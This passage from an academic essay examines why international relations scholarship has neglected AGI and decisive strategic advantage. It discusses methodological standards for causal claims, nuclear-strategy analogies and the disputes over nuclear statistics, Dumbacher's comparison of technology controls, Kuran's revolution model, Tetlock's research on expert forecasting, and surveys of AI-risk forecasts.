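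Later authors have not always cited the article for its discussion of general AI. Bode lists it under the balance of power, next to a 2023 article on military AI in the United States, China and Russia, as an example of work on security competition and the supposed arms race. Her review does not mention that the article considers general AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they suggest that AGI might be less subject than people to cognitive limits and emotion, and so might reduce the number of wars that begin in misperception. They cite it in a footnote with four other works and give no page number. Neither Bode nor Rendall and colleagues treat the article as the start of a debate that others continued, though two citations are not enough to judge its influence.

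Rendall and colleagues also cite Payne's 2018 article to caution against too much confidence in machines. Payne argued that AI relies on recognising patterns and so is poorly suited to tasks that require empathy or a grasp of context. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a system that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne's argument was about narrow AI, so Rendall and colleagues, writing about AGI, had to work out for themselves how far it applied. They apply it to systems that fall short of superintelligence.

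### What the restrictions did to the literature

A scope restriction is usually sensible for a single article because it tells readers which systems the conclusions cover and can make those conclusions easier to test. Horowitz argues, for example, that if commercial firms produce the AI that armed forces need, it will spread quickly and the first state to adopt it will gain little. If the important applications come from military laboratories, rivals will find them harder to copy and early leads will be larger. A researcher in 2030 could check which armed forces had acquired a given application and where they got it, but could not do the same for AGI unless it existed by then.

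But scholars couldn't fully test claims about narrow AI in 2018 either, and Horowitz called forecasts of its consequences "necessarily tentative". They can now gather evidence on some steps in the arguments about AGI. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, and naval engineers can estimate how well a given sensor finds submarines. The distinction between narrow AI and AGI therefore doesn't exactly match the distinction between what scholars can and can't study.

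If every author leaves AGI for someone else, the journals will contain nothing about it, even though each article may be sound and no author need intend that result. Each reason for leaving AGI out would stop applying under different conditions. Authors who thought AGI too distant should return to it when forecasts move closer. Those who thought their methods unsuitable would have to wait until AGI existed and had left some record, which may be too late to advise anyone. A short scope restriction often doesn't make clear which reason the author had, so later readers can't tell when it no longer applies.

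Horowitz and Payne both gave the lack of work on AI as a reason for writing about it. They could manage without an existing literature because they had older theory to draw on, Horowitz from research on military innovation and Payne from comparison with nuclear weapons. An author writing on AGI can also borrow theory, as Rendall and colleagues do with the security dilemma, but has more to establish in one article. Horowitz could take for granted that image-recognition programs existed. Someone writing about a decisive advantage has to explain why AGI deserves attention, what it could do and how a government would turn that into power before reaching the question that interests IR scholars.

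When Rendall and colleagues discuss how two sides might both expect to win a war, they cite Fearon's 1995 article in *International Organization* and Payne's in *Survival*. For the claim of decisive advantage, they cite only sources from outside the core IR journals: Bostrom's book, a blog essay, an essay in *Isonomia Quarterly* and two chapters from a volume on AI safety.

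## Evidence from historical cases and technologies without precedent

IR scholars usually predict how a new technology will affect world politics by studying what earlier technologies did. They cannot study AGI this way, because on most definitions no state has ever had it. How much this counts against a paper depends on what its referees think a causal argument requires.

### What referees ask of a causal claim

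Referee reports are private, so the best guide to referees' standards is the textbooks many of them learned from. In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba ask researchers to derive from a theory as many observable implications as they can, which are facts that someone should be able to find if the theory is true. For example, if trade sanctions persuade governments to give up nuclear weapons programmes, then programmes should end more often in countries that depend heavily on trade, and ministers there should complain about the cost of the sanctions.

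King, Keohane and Verba also warn against choosing cases by their outcome. A researcher might examine five wars, find that in each war one side had recently gained a new weapon, and conclude that new weapons cause wars. But fifty other new weapons may have appeared without a war following. To avoid this mistake, researchers choose cases by a stated rule and include cases with different outcomes.

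Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) explains how much a single piece of evidence can prove. A theory fails a "hoop test" if the evidence is missing but gains little if the evidence is found, as when a detective checks whether a suspect was in town on the day of a murder. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a theory, but its absence doesn't refute it. Van Evera also advises doctoral students to avoid dissertations that mainly predict the future, because events may overtake them.

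In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), Alexander George and Andrew Bennett tell researchers to ask the same questions of every case. They also recommend process tracing, checking whether each step of a proposed process happened. For instance, if a government gave way in a crisis because its rival had more warheads, the records of its meetings should show ministers worrying about the number of warheads.

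Scholars prefer different kinds of evidence. Daniel Maliniak, Amy Oakes, Susan Peterson and Michael Tierney compared TRIP's surveys with the contents of twelve leading journals in a 2011 article in *International Studies Quarterly*. Three times as many IR scholars in the United States said they mainly used qualitative methods as said they mainly used quantitative ones, yet quantitative methods were the most common in recent articles in the top journals. A paper on AGI may therefore go to one referee who wants a dataset and another who wants archival documents, neither of which it can provide.

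None of the textbooks rules out studying unique events. King, Keohane and Verba discuss the theory that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, which happened only once. If the theory is right, rock laid down at that time should contain unusual amounts of iridium, a metal common in meteorites, and geologists found that it does. A theory about an event that has not yet happened cannot be tested this way, because the event has left no traces.

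### Applying the standard to one sentence

If a paper argued that the first state with AGI will dominate the others, a referee who follows the textbooks would begin by asking for cases, and there are none. Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset of threats between states, discussed below, records whether the state making each threat had nuclear weapons. A similar column for AGI would contain only "no", and no statistical method can estimate the effect of something that never varies.

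The author could widen the category to all states that were first to acquire a powerful technology. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in those years. The author could reply that the United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948 and that AGI would give a much larger advantage. The referee would then want evidence that AGI differs from nuclear weapons in the advantage it gives, and the author would again have no historical cases to cite.

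The cause is also hard to measure. A researcher who agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI has already arrived would code today's United States differently from one who agreed with Lindsay. They might also disagree about what it means for a state to "have" AGI when a private company owns the system.

The outcome, domination, is even harder to study. If it means decisive strategic advantage, no state has ever achieved it, so the outcome has never varied either. Even if a state appeared to achieve it, researchers would have to wait to see whether its position lasted. A looser definition, such as winning most disputes with other great powers, would be easier to observe, but the United States might have met it in the 1990s without AGI.

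The first state to build AGI will probably be the United States or China, which are already the two most powerful states. If one of them later dominated the world, scholars would struggle to say how much of its dominance was due to AGI and how much to its existing wealth and armed forces. In other research, they deal with this problem by comparing states that are similar in everything except the suspected cause, but they could make few such comparisons if only one or two states had AGI.

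The author could still break the process into steps. AI would have to speed up AI research, the speed-up would have to widen the leader's advantage, the leader would have to turn the advantage into weapons or intelligence, and rivals would have to give way. Each step has observable implications, some of which researchers can already look for. If AI systems did not speed up AI research at all, the usual argument would fail a hoop test. But passing that test would be little evidence about whether rivals would give way. A referee who thought each step 80 per cent likely, given the steps before it, would think the whole process only about 41 per cent likely (0.8⁴).

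An author could try to get through review by asking instead whether states with a temporary monopoly on a military technology have won more concessions from their rivals, and mentioning AGI only in the introduction as a reason to care. That paper might well be publishable, but it would be about past technologies.

### Nuclear strategy as theory without cases

IR scholars have accepted arguments without historical cases to support them before, above all about nuclear war. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited, Bernard Brodie, a political scientist then at Yale, argued that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars but would now exist mainly to prevent them. He reasoned from what the bomb could do. If one bomb could destroy a city and no defence could stop every bomber, a country that attacked first would still lose cities to retaliation, provided that the other side's bombs survived.

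In the 1950s much of this work took place at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation funded largely by the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician there, doubted that American bombs would survive a surprise attack. He published the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 as "The Delicate Balance of Terror". To retaliate, a force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the order to strike back, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy the targets despite any shelters. Failure at any step would make the threat empty. Nobody had fought such a war, but engineers could check many of the steps, for example by calculating how far a bomber could fly on its fuel.

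Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND, relied more on logic. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling used the example to explain how two nuclear powers could end up in a war that neither wanted.

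Nuclear strategists wrote for academic journals as well as for officials and magazine readers. Brodie's article "Strategy as a Science" appeared in *World Politics* in 1949, and Schelling first published parts of his book in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. So at least two journals that IR scholars now rank highly published theory about nuclear-age strategy when there were almost no cases to test it on. *World Politics* had begun only in 1948 and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1957, so their editors had little tradition to defend at the time.

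The comparison with AGI is imperfect because nuclear strategists were writing about a weapon that existed. Gavin (2020) notes in *How Dangerous?* that the United States used nuclear weapons twice in one week of 1945, and nobody has used them since. Brodie and his colleagues knew what had happened to Hiroshima and could study tests of later weapons. A writer on decisive advantage has to argue about what AGI could do before asking how states would respond.

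The strategists' reasoning also failed to settle the questions they raised. *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, by the historian Francis Gavin (2014), describes a lecture that the political scientist Robert Jervis gave in March 2014. Jervis asked why American leaders had bought and deployed weapons in ways that seemed to ignore the main conclusions of nuclear theory. He also wondered whether scholars had been prescribing when they thought they were describing. Theory without cases can therefore enter the journals and shape a field even if no one can show that it is right.

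### The dispute over nuclear statistics

By 2013 scholars had more than sixty years of crises between nuclear-armed states to study. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* used statistics to test whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied compellent threats, which demand that an opponent change its behaviour, for instance by leaving occupied territory. Their dataset covered about 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, according to a summary by CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed with such threats. They argued that a compellent threat works best if the challenger can credibly seize what it wants or punish the opponent with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are poor tools for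 either purpose.

Matthew Kroenig compared nuclear powers with one another in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). In 52 observations of pairs of states in nuclear crises, he found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even when he controlled for conventional military strength and for the fact that states choose which crises to enter. In a post on the IR blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig defended the source of his crisis data as one that scholars had long accepted, and acknowledged that some readers saw a tension between the two articles. They can both be right, since a larger arsenal might help against another nuclear power even if having an arsenal does not make a demand more successful.

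Gavin criticised both articles in a 2014 forum run by H-Diplo and the International Security Studies Forum, which bring together diplomatic historians and security scholars. Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser replied jointly, and Gavin responded that June. His main objection was that their methods could not explain the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962, the most dangerous nuclear crisis in history. He was not much reassured by results about confrontations over places such as Haiti or El Salvador, where nuclear weapons may not have mattered at all. Because a single failure could kill millions of people, he cared more about the exceptional case than the average one.

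Gavin also questioned whether anyone could count nuclear crises reliably. Scholars disagree about when a crisis becomes nuclear, and the winner may be hard to identify or may change over time. Leaders also learn during a crisis. He suggests that President Kennedy might have chosen very differently over Cuba if he had had to decide on 16 October 1962 instead of having almost two weeks to think.

The most serious statistical problem is that datasets of crises leave out disputes that are settled before a crisis begins. Suppose a nuclear power has 100 disputes, its opponents quietly give way in 80 of them, and it wins 10 of the 20 that become crises. It has got its way 90 per cent of the time, but a dataset of crises would show a success rate of 50 per cent. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) explains that the states left in an escalating crisis tend to be evenly matched because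 those with less at stake or weaker forces have usually dropped out. The same problem would affect any future study of AGI, because a state that dominated the others might seldom need to threaten them.

Gavin quotes a reply from Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser that qualitative methods were "particularly ill equipped for assessing causality". He pointed out that all three had used case studies in earlier work to show how their theories operated. He accepted that statistics had clarified many questions in IR, and said he would use them to study the link between smoking and cancer, but with far more than 52 or 210 cases.

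Later work has not resolved the dispute. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, Green, Long and colleagues (2019) argued about how to classify such crises. Brendan Green and Austin Long agreed with their opponents that nuclear crises differ in kind, which makes a statistical estimate across all of them harder to interpret. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) reported that statistical studies of nuclear superiority had produced conflicting results. If scholars can't agree on whether superiority helped in dozens of observed crises, they are unlikely to agree on how much AGI would help in a crisis nobody has seen. The best journals still published their disagreement, so an uncertain answer did not prevent publication once scholars had data.

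Gavin also wrote that the demand for variation affects which topics scholars choose. He imagined a woman with graduate training in political science who becomes a national security official and is desperate to know why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Political scientists rarely study the question, he wrote, because they have little incentive to research subjects with "no variation on the dependent variable", the outcome that a theory is meant to explain. This is one critic's account, and he mentions experiments on public attitudes to nuclear use as an exception. But it suggests that the standard can deter scholars from studying a subject before any referee applies it. Human extinction and permanent domination by one state also lack variation, since neither has ever happened.

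### Models, games and conditional arguments

An author without historical cases can use a formal model, stating assumptions mathematically and working out what follows from them. Suppose that the capability of the leading state's AI doubles every *d* months and that a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader's system is then always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival's. With a six-month lead, this ratio is about 1.4 if capability doubles every twelve months and 64 if it doubles every month.

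The model shows why writers who expect an intelligence explosion think a short lead could be decisive. But the author has to assume how fast capability will double and that a system 64 times as capable would win a war, and a sceptical referee can reject those assumptions without finding any error in the mathematics. IR journals do publish formal models, and authors can adapt the established bargaining model of preventive war. But Gavin cites a survey by Paul Avey and Michael Desch in which senior national security officials often rated formal models as not very useful or not useful at all.

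In a wargame, people play the leaders of states or other organisations and respond to one another's moves. Schelling ran such games for American officials during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues have written about Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. They drew on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. Games can uncover choices that a lone author would overlook, such as a company's refusal to share its system with its government.

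But the designers of a game decide what the technology can do. If the rules allow AGI to find every submarine, a player with AGI may well dominate, but the result is weak evidence about real submarines. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may take risks that real leaders would not. A game about AGI has the added difficulty that a human must play the part of a system that is supposed to be smarter than any human.

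In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, takes a conditional approach. He says that as a scholar of international security he cannot speak with confidence about how likely AGI is to arrive soon, so he assumes that it does and asks what the history of war implies. He argues that AGI might find the best strategy available, but that the strategy would still be a gamble. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, for instance, depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. Had they recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off the advancing German army.

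This lets an author use real cases and avoid a dispute about dates, but the answer depends on which facts about today's world the author carries over into the imagined one. Weisiger thinks a disarming nuclear strike would remain almost unthinkable in a world where hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. People who believe in decisive advantage doubt that hiding them would still be easier once AGI existed. The events of 1940 can't settle that question, because both armies consisted of humans with similar abilities. Weisiger partly addresses the doubt by considering an AGI that makes the battlefield transparent, then relies on other limits, such as the difficulty of governing a hostile population.

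### Dumbacher's analogy

In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects to comparisons between AGI and nuclear weapons. She argues that AGI would be an information technology and would have military effects only when someone connected it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a water plant. She therefore classes it as non-kinetic, meaning roughly that it does not itself destroy things by physical force.

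Dumbacher then compares how states have controlled nine technologies.

| Technology | Dumbacher's class | Controls she lists |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Non-kinetic | UN expert reports, confidence-building measures |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Non-kinetic | Spectrum regulations, International Telecommunication Union |
| Automation | Non-kinetic | None |
| Aviation | Kinetic | Chicago Convention, International Civil Aviation Organization |
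| Chemical compounds | Kinetic | Geneva Protocol, Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate |
| Biological compounds | Kinetic | Geneva Protocol, Biological Weapons Convention |
| Spaceflight | Kinetic | Outer Space Treaty, satellite registration |
| Nuclear fission | Kinetic | Non-Proliferation Treaty, bilateral arms control |
| Autonomy | Kinetic | Political declaration on military AI |

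She concludes that states have placed weak controls on non-kinetic technologies and will probably do the same with AGI. The harms of such technologies are less tangible and their uses more varied, so leaders feel less urgency, especially if controls would require them to give up an advantage.

The comparison meets some of the textbook demands, with nine cases, an outcome that varies and a proposed reason for the variation. But Dumbacher gives no rule for choosing the nine, and the line between kinetic and non-kinetic technologies is hard to draw. She lists precision-guided munitions under automation, which she calls non-kinetic, and autonomous munitions under autonomy, which she calls kinetic. A missile that steers itself to a target could belong to either. AGI would be able to control such missiles, so it could plausibly count as kinetic too.

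Two of the cases also fit the pattern poorly. Dumbacher writes that non-kinetic technologies have at best been subject to informal arrangements, but the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, which govern use of the spectrum, are a treaty that binds its members. Conversely, she classes autonomy as kinetic, but the political declaration she lists for it is not legally binding.

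The rest may depend on whether inspectors can see and count a technology, rather than on its physical force. Inspectors can count missiles and measure stocks of uranium, but they can't easily count copies of a computer program. Dumbacher similarly notes that arms control has relied on visible tests and quantities. If visibility is the reason, AGI may be less like other software than she suggests. Companies train the most advanced systems on large numbers of specialised chips, which governments could count, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city.

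Dumbacher's analogy also concerns whether states will agree on controls, which is a different question from whether one state will dominate. Weak controls are compatible with either a single dominant state or a long rivalry among equals. She does say that AGI could cause strategic surprise, but only if its applications were both transparent and integrated into military capabilities. Her example of Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is hard to reconcile with the transparency condition, because the program kept working only as long as it stayed hidden.

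Using historical analogies to test the claim about domination would require a different table. It might list every technology since 1800 that changed production in most industries or gave one state a weapon that others lacked, along with how long the first state kept its lead and what it gained from its rivals in that time. Steam power, in which Britain had an early lead, would qualify, as would nuclear weapons, on which the American monopoly lasted only four years.

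## Distrust of forecasting after the end of the Cold War

Most arguments about AGI are forecasts, and IR scholars have had a particular reason to distrust forecasts since the Cold War ended. In 1989 the Berlin Wall fell and Soviet leaders let their allies in Eastern Europe break away, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved. Kitchen (2010), in *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, calls this arguably the most important event for the discipline since Aberystwyth created the first chair in the subject in 1919, and writes that academics in the field "almost universally failed to predict it".

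### Gaddis's charge and the replies

The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War* (*International Security*, 1992) that the discipline's theorists had not come close to anticipating how the Cold War would end. He examined behaviouralists, who looked for regularities in data on what states do, structuralists, who reasoned from the distribution of power, and a looser group who studied how world politics evolves over long periods. Gaddis judged them on their ability to forecast because many had promised that a scientific study of politics would make forecasting possible. In his view they had done no better than scholars using the older methods they hoped to replace. He wanted them to keep their scientific tools but also use narrative, analogy and imagination.

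Kenneth Waltz, the best-known structural theorist, already had an answer to the complaint that theories like his had failed to predict the end of the Cold War. He had written in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that nobody expects the theory of gravity to explain the wayward path of a falling leaf. Similarly, his own theory could explain why great powers balance against one another without predicting when one of them would stop. But Waltz had also argued that a world with two great powers was especially stable, so he couldn't easily claim that his theory had no bearing on when that world would end.

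William Wohlforth defended realism more specifically in *International Security* two years after Gaddis's article. He argued that Soviet leaders retreated because they saw their country falling behind, a kind of cause that realists emphasise. Someone who knew how those leaders saw their decline might have expected some kind of retreat, though probably not its date. *Theory, politics, and the Cold War*, a review of research on Russian foreign policy, points out that rival approaches also got the Cold War wrong. Scholars therefore could not simply drop realism and go on forecasting.

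Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued in "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2000) that scholars can't make point predictions about world politics because it is an open system. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because hardly anything disturbs the moon's path, but a leader's illness or a new invention can change a political outcome. People also learn from predictions. If scholars show that a certain kind of crisis usually ends in war, governments may handle the next one differently. Aeon's "Without chaos theory, social science will never understand the world" similarly argues, for general readers, that the search for regular patterns in social life is futile.

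Bernstein and his co-authors still wanted scholars to write about the future. They recommended scenarios, in which an author tells several plausible stories about how the present could develop, identifies the forces behind each, and lists early signs that would show which one is under way. An article on AGI could tell one story in which several states reach AGI within months of one another and another in which a single company pulls far ahead. A growing gap between the best American and Chinese systems would be an early sign of the second. A respected IR journal had published this method fourteen years before Bostrom's book appeared.

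### Kuran's model of surprise

Timur Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), an article in *World Politics*, explains why the revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them. Kuran, an economist, distinguishes what people privately want from what they say in public. East Europeans who disliked their governments hid it, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. At Kuran's request, a German polling institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected the revolution. About three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

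The mathematics appears in an earlier version of the theory, which Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, applied to France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. Let *S* be the share of society that a person expects to side with the opposition in public. Let *x* be what that person privately wants, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. The person joins the opposition when

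*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* is the reward for openly supporting the opposition, and *f* is the reward for openly supporting the government. Each grows with the number of people already on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views. A person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the two sides of the inequality are equal. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) had earlier used thresholds to study riots, which become safer to join as they grow because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

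Suppose a society has ten members, whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, which makes the opposition 10 per cent of society. Nobody else joins, because the next two people are waiting for 20 per cent. Now suppose an official insults one of those two, which lowers that person's threshold to 10. That person joins and brings the opposition to 20 per cent, which is enough for the other to join. The opposition is then 30 per cent, enough for the fourth person, and so on until everyone except the person with a threshold of 100 is protesting.

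The table compares this with two other societies.

| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Average | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 0, then 20 for each of the other nine | 18 | 1 |

The society in the last row is by far the readiest to revolt, yet it stays quiet. A foreign analyst who measured average discontent perfectly would worry about the wrong country. To choose correctly, the analyst would need to know each person's threshold to within ten points, and these people hide their opinions. According to Macy and Evtushenko in *Sociological Science*, researchers have used related models to study events such as crime sprees, failed share offerings and defections from political parties.

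Revolutions are easier to explain afterward than to predict. Once a government has fallen, people who kept silent for years describe their grievances, and historians use them to explain why it had to fall. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Kuran reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress the unrest. Kuran also notes that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland weeks before the Tsar fell, expected his generation to die before a revolution came to Russia.

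Some kinds of forecast are still possible under the model. Suppose that in the first society there is a 2 per cent chance each month of an incident that makes a second person join. The chance of a revolution within ten years is then 91 per cent (1 − 0.98¹²⁰). An analyst who understood the society could say that its government would probably fall within a decade, but could not name the year.

The model also applies only loosely to AI. In the model, revolutions are hard to foresee because people conceal their opinions from the police, whereas researchers can test AI systems repeatedly and publish the results. Companies keep some systems secret, and small differences could still determine when AI begins to speed up its own development. But showing that AGI is unforeseeable would require a separate argument.

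### How accurate experts have been

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring how well experts forecast politics, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic affairs for a living, and by 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 forecasts from them. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues, says that most of the questions could be settled within one, three or five years.

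A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25 either way. The more confident forecaster has a lower average penalty only if events given a 90 per cent chance happen more than 70 per cent of the time.

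Tetlock's experts did little better on average than they would have by assigning every outcome equal odds, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who combined several, particularly on long-range questions in their own specialities. Accuracy fell close to chance for forecasts five years ahead.

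This gives IR scholars good reason to distrust a colleague who predicts what AGI will do to the balance of power in 2040, but they should be just as suspicious of one who confidently predicts that it will do nothing. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports similar overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were answering survey questions, so the results reflect their intuitions rather than the written reports of intelligence agencies. Yet agencies and experts working carefully have also been badly wrong. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of how analysts misjudged the 2022 invasion, reports that the attack itself was no surprise, but that leading experts had been remarkably certain Russia would win quickly.

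Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of events, mostly less than a year away. The team that Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. It gave its volunteers short training in probability, put them into groups and gave more weight to forecasts from those with good records. Roughly the top 2 per cent of the volunteers became known as superforecasters.

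There is less evidence about forecasts of the distant future, which matter more for AGI. *Long range subjective probability*, by Tetlock and colleagues, returns to questions from 1988 and 1997 that could be fully settled only in 2022. The questions were about things that change slowly, such as national borders and which states have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to borders. So expertise can help over 25 years on some subjects. But a forecaster could do well on these subjects by assuming that little would change, and anyone who forecasts that AGI will overturn the balance of power is assuming the opposite.

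### Conflict forecasting in peace research

Researchers who study the causes of war and peace never gave up forecasting. In 2010 the *American Journal of Political Science* published a CIA-funded model by Jack Goldstone and colleagues that predicted civil wars and other kinds of political instability two years ahead. The model used only four variables, including a country's type of government and its infant mortality, and distinguished countries that became unstable from those that did not with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

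In the same year Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke published a warning in the *Journal of Peace Research* about ordinary conflict research. They took two famous statistical models that had been used to identify several significant causes of civil war, and checked how well each predicted the wars in its own data. One model never put the probability of war at 50 percent or more in any country where war then broke out. A variable can therefore be statistically significant and almost useless for prediction. On this view, forecasting makes explanations more rigorous, because a theory that fits past wars by luck will fail on new ones.

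The *Journal of Peace Research* devoted an issue to forecasting in 2017, and in 2019 it published an account of ViEWS, an early-warning system led by Håvard Hegre at Uppsala University. Every month the ViEWS team estimates the risk of political violence in each of the following 36 months, both for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. At first the system covered only Africa. The team fits statistical models to past data on subjects such as conflict, population and political institutions, then combines their forecasts. When new data arrive, the team can compare each estimate with what happened and change the models.

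A single set of forecasts for some fifty African countries contains about 1,800 monthly predictions, so the ViEWS team soon learns whether its methods work. Someone who forecasts a war caused by AGI may never get even one result to learn from. Some students of strategy doubt that counting wars helps in any case. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Lawrence Freedman's history of ideas about future war, one reviewer objects that wars between states are rare and each is unique. If that is right, conflict forecasters are grouping events that don't belong together. But their correct predictions about internal conflicts are some evidence that the groups are useful.

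### Forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers how likely a catastrophe or human extinction was by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, trying to persuade one another and earning rewards for good arguments. The table gives their median answers.

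| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Months of discussion hardly reduced the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts may have known more about AI, but people who believe AI is dangerous are also more likely to become experts on its dangers. The superforecasters had better records on short-range political questions, but that skill may not help in forecasting a new technology over 78 years.

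The institute later checked the forecasts that could be scored by then and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. These errors count against citing the superforecasters as proof that progress would be slow. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that humans will keep control.

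IR specialists will also forecast when asked. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 350 experts on foreign policy, AI, security and law for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how concentrated they expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to be in 2035, and how coherent they expected its governance to be. They largely agreed on governance, with more than 80 per cent giving a score below 50 and an average score of 32.

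Respondents disagreed about how many actors would be able to build the most advanced systems. About 46 per cent expected only two or three, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 per cent chose a score near the middle, so an average would have reflected few respondents' views.

The respondents also said what would change their minds. More than 60 per cent thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate capabilities, and 53 per cent thought the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65 per cent expected a major open-source release to spread capabilities. These answers amount to conditional forecasts, which can be partly checked if one of the events happens.

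Respondents expressed little confidence in their answers, which is appropriate given Tetlock's results. The Council on Foreign Relations did not ask when AGI would arrive or whether AI might cause extinction, and predicting two or three leading actors is different from predicting that one state will dominate the rest. Still, the survey suggests that many people close to the discipline will make a forecast about AI almost a decade ahead if they can give a rough number and admit that they are unsure.

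### Odds of doom without a base rate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction set off a public comparison of such figures. Gunitsky lists 10 to 20 per cent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He objects that these figures confuse risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because anyone can calculate the odds. Under uncertainty there are no past cases to calculate odds from, and there is no record of earlier species that built superintelligence. He argues that stating a percentage treats uncertainty as risk and creates "an illusion of precision".

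Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but that almost nobody outside would accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. A referee at an IR journal is likely to read the number as an outsider does and ask how the author calculated it.

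Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of confidence, reply that a probability estimate can be useful without data on past cases. For example, a safeguard that costs 1 billion dollars and would prevent a loss of 1,000 billion is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.1 per cent. A government that refuses to estimate that chance must still decide whether to buy the safeguard, and so acts as if the chance were above or below that level. Gunitsky accepts part of this reply. He does not object to percentages as long as everyone understands that they express subjective confidence, and he calls the debate "Bayesian territory".

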